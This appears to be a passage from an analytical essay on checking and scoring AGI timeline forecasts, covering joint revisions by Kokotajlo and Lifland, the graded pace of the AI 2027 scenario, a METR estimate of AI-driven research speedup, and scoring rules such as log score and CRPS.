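From April 2025 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about 2.5 years later and Lifland's about 3.5. The passing of time explains only a little of this shift. If a forecaster had given AGI a 4% chance of arriving in those nine months and it didn't arrive, their new median would be the old 52% date, which is just slightly later.

The moves can be split the same way as errors. The square of the average move (3 years) is 9, and the average of the squared moves is 9.25, so 97% of the movement was shared. Only 53% of the movement between 2021 and April 2025 was shared, because Lifland moved much further than Kokotajlo. In April 2026 both moved about a year and a half in the same direction, so nearly all of that movement was shared.

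These joint moves set a minimum for the error the two forecasts share. The average of the two medians moved from the start of 2030 in April 2025 to the start of 2033 in January 2026, so whenever AGI arrives, at least one of those averages will be wrong by at least a year and a half. The gap between the medians was three years at the first date and four at the second, and a reader could not have predicted from either figure a joint move as large as the gap itself.

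Until the event resolves, though, nobody can say which of the two averages was worse. By April 2026 the authors thought they had gone too far in 2025, but they were judging their earlier forecast by their later one. Joint moves also don't show that anyone made a mistake, because two forecasters who respond correctly to the same surprising news will move together. The 2025 delay was due in large part to faults in the old model, which the December rebuild corrected, while the April 2026 move was due more to new measurements. And if authors never revised their forecasts, there would be no joint moves from which to set a lower bound on their common error, however large it was.

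### Checking revisions before the outcome

The probability of a fixed event is easier to check than a median. Suppose Osei gives a 50% chance that a tunnel will open before 2030. Write p for Osei's probability now and q for the probability after the next piece of news. If Osei uses evidence well, q will equal p on average, because Osei would already have moved if the news were likely to push one way. It follows that:

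average of (q − p)² = p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q)

Once it is known whether the tunnel opened in time, q is 1 or 0 and the last term is zero. Over the life of the question, the squared changes should therefore add up to p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.25 for a forecast that starts at 50%. If Osei goes from 50% to 80%, then 45%, 85% and 40%, the total is already 0.575 before the tunnel is finished, so Osei is probably overreacting to news. A single forecast can exceed the expected total by luck, so the check works best over many questions.

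The AGI history above consists of medians, which have no such allowance. The check requires authors to publish in every update the probability of the same event by the same date, such as an Automated Coder by the end of 2029.

Looking at the early and late dates separately also helps. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from mid-2032 to January 2030, and his 90% date moved from 2085 to 2070, but his 10% date stayed in mid-2027. The August forecast also assumed no deliberate slowdown, which should have made all three dates earlier, if anything. He had become more confident that it would arrive by 2030 but no more open to its arriving within the next year, and the next surprise came at that early end.

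### One source that moved everyone

The biggest influence on the November 2026 update was a METR report on Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR spent eleven weeks investigating, with access to internal data and staff. It estimated that the combined benchmark score of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculated their 1.7-fold speedup from these figures.

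Besides the filtered August model, which gave February 2027, they used several simpler methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the trend in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending staff estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. The dates span about a year and a half, but most of these methods depend on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Outsiders also can't check much of that data because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to its main conclusions.

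Tadepalli suggests that the acceleration could also have come from faster growth in computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments, and a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli also distrusts the staff estimates, which reached twelvefold in informal polls. Even a sevenfold speedup of each researcher would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. Answers to a survey at OpenAI imply a speedup of about 1.3-fold, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

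If Tadepalli is right, all the authors moved too far at once, and comparing their dates would not reveal the error. Mowshowitz also puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but thinks people should have made many of these revisions months earlier. On that view, the authors' August dates were all wrong in the other direction.

### Grading the scenario's pace

The scenario provides another early check because it includes dozens of predictions for dates before the main event. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each numerical prediction a pace. A pace of 1 means events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. Overall, they put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

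The accuracy of the scenario's predictions varied a lot. It predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as predicted.

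Whether progress on METR's time horizons kept up with the forecast depends on which version of the forecast one uses. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. A group that wants its forecast graded fairly later should archive the numbers behind its charts.

In the scenario, coding automation is nearly complete by the start of 2027, about 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of that pace, the same progress would take 32 months and end in late 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved their estimate to mid-2028.

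The same arithmetic can test the authors' medians. Reaching a superhuman coder in mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median in April 2025, required progress at about 54% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland's median of 2030 required only about 33%. Measured progress was faster than both, so both medians were too late unless progress slows. But the grade is a better check on Kokotajlo's early views than on Lifland's, because Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

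The estimated pace also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging over categories of prediction gives 65%, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75% and their median is 84%, although the authors consider the last two figures less reliable. By August 2026 they put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, with 75% as a central figure, which implies an Automated Coder in mid-2027. However, they had dropped some old predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which may account for some of the improvement.

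The scenario did worse on politics and public opinion. Its largest error was on a survey measure of how prominent AI is in the public mind. In the scenario, China merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but this did not happen.

The estimated speedup in November was 1.7-fold, a level the scenario reaches in April 2027. On that measure, progress was five months ahead, having covered 24 months of the scenario in 19, a pace of about 126%. The figure depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration, and in August the same kind of measure was among those furthest behind. Because the measured pace can go from well below 100% to well above it in three months, it is a rough guide to the date of the main event.

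### Scoring the forecasts at resolution

Once the event happens, the authors can score their own distributions and the pool with either of two rules that suit forecasts of dates. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the actual date, and higher is better. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) compares, at every date, the forecaster's probability that the event would have happened by then with the truth, which is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, and adds up the squared differences over time. Lower is better, and for a forecast of a single date with no uncertainty, the CRPS equals the error in years. Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

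Osei expects the tunnel to take 3 years and Brandt expects 9, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. The table shows the scores if it takes 6 or 10 years.

| Forecast | Log score, 6 years | CRPS, 6 years | Log score, 10 years | CRPS, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osei | −2.74 | 1.99 | −7.74 | 5.87 |
| Brandt | −2.74 | 1.99 | −1.74 | 0.66 |
| Linear pool | −2.74 | 1.04 | −2.43 | 2.32 |
| Quantile average | −1.61 | 0.47 | −3.61 | 2.91 |

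If the tunnel takes 10 years, Osei's log score is 6 points below Brandt's, so Brandt's curve was about 400 times as high at that point. The linear pool's score is only 0.69 below Brandt's. With two authors, it can never be further below the better author's score, because the average of two heights is at least half of the larger. Quantile averaging has no such limit, but it wins easily if the tunnel takes 6 years. Since the winner depends on the outcome, the authors need to choose their pooling rule before they know how long the tunnel takes.

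CRPS needs a final date, such as 2050, because a forecast with some chance of "never" would otherwise get an infinitely bad score when the event happens. The log score can also compare forecasts before the event happens. Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast gave a 10% chance that there would be no Automated Coder by the end of April 2030, and Lifland's gave just under 50%. If none exists by then, the evidence will favour Lifland's forecast by nearly five to one.

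This holds only if nobody deliberately slows AI development, which both forecasts assume. In November the authors called for a pause. If one happens, the forecasts won't count as right or wrong, and people may argue about whether a modest slowdown was enough to void them. The authors should say in advance what counts as a slowdown, and who decides whether an Automated Coder exists when the evidence is inside a private company.

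### How many questions it takes

Detecting a single correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 resolved questions. Testing whether the gap between co-authors or their stated confidence better predicts error takes far more, because both correlations are uncertain. Suppose stated confidence correlates at 0.3 with error, the gap correlates at 0.1 with error, and the two measures correlate at 0.3 with each other. An analyst then needs about 250 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the gap's correlation with error is 0.2, the number rises to about 1,000.

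A group that published a dozen new questions in each quarterly update would take more than five years to reach 250 questions, and would need longer if the outcomes were related. LEAP could get there sooner, but few of its questions have resolved yet.
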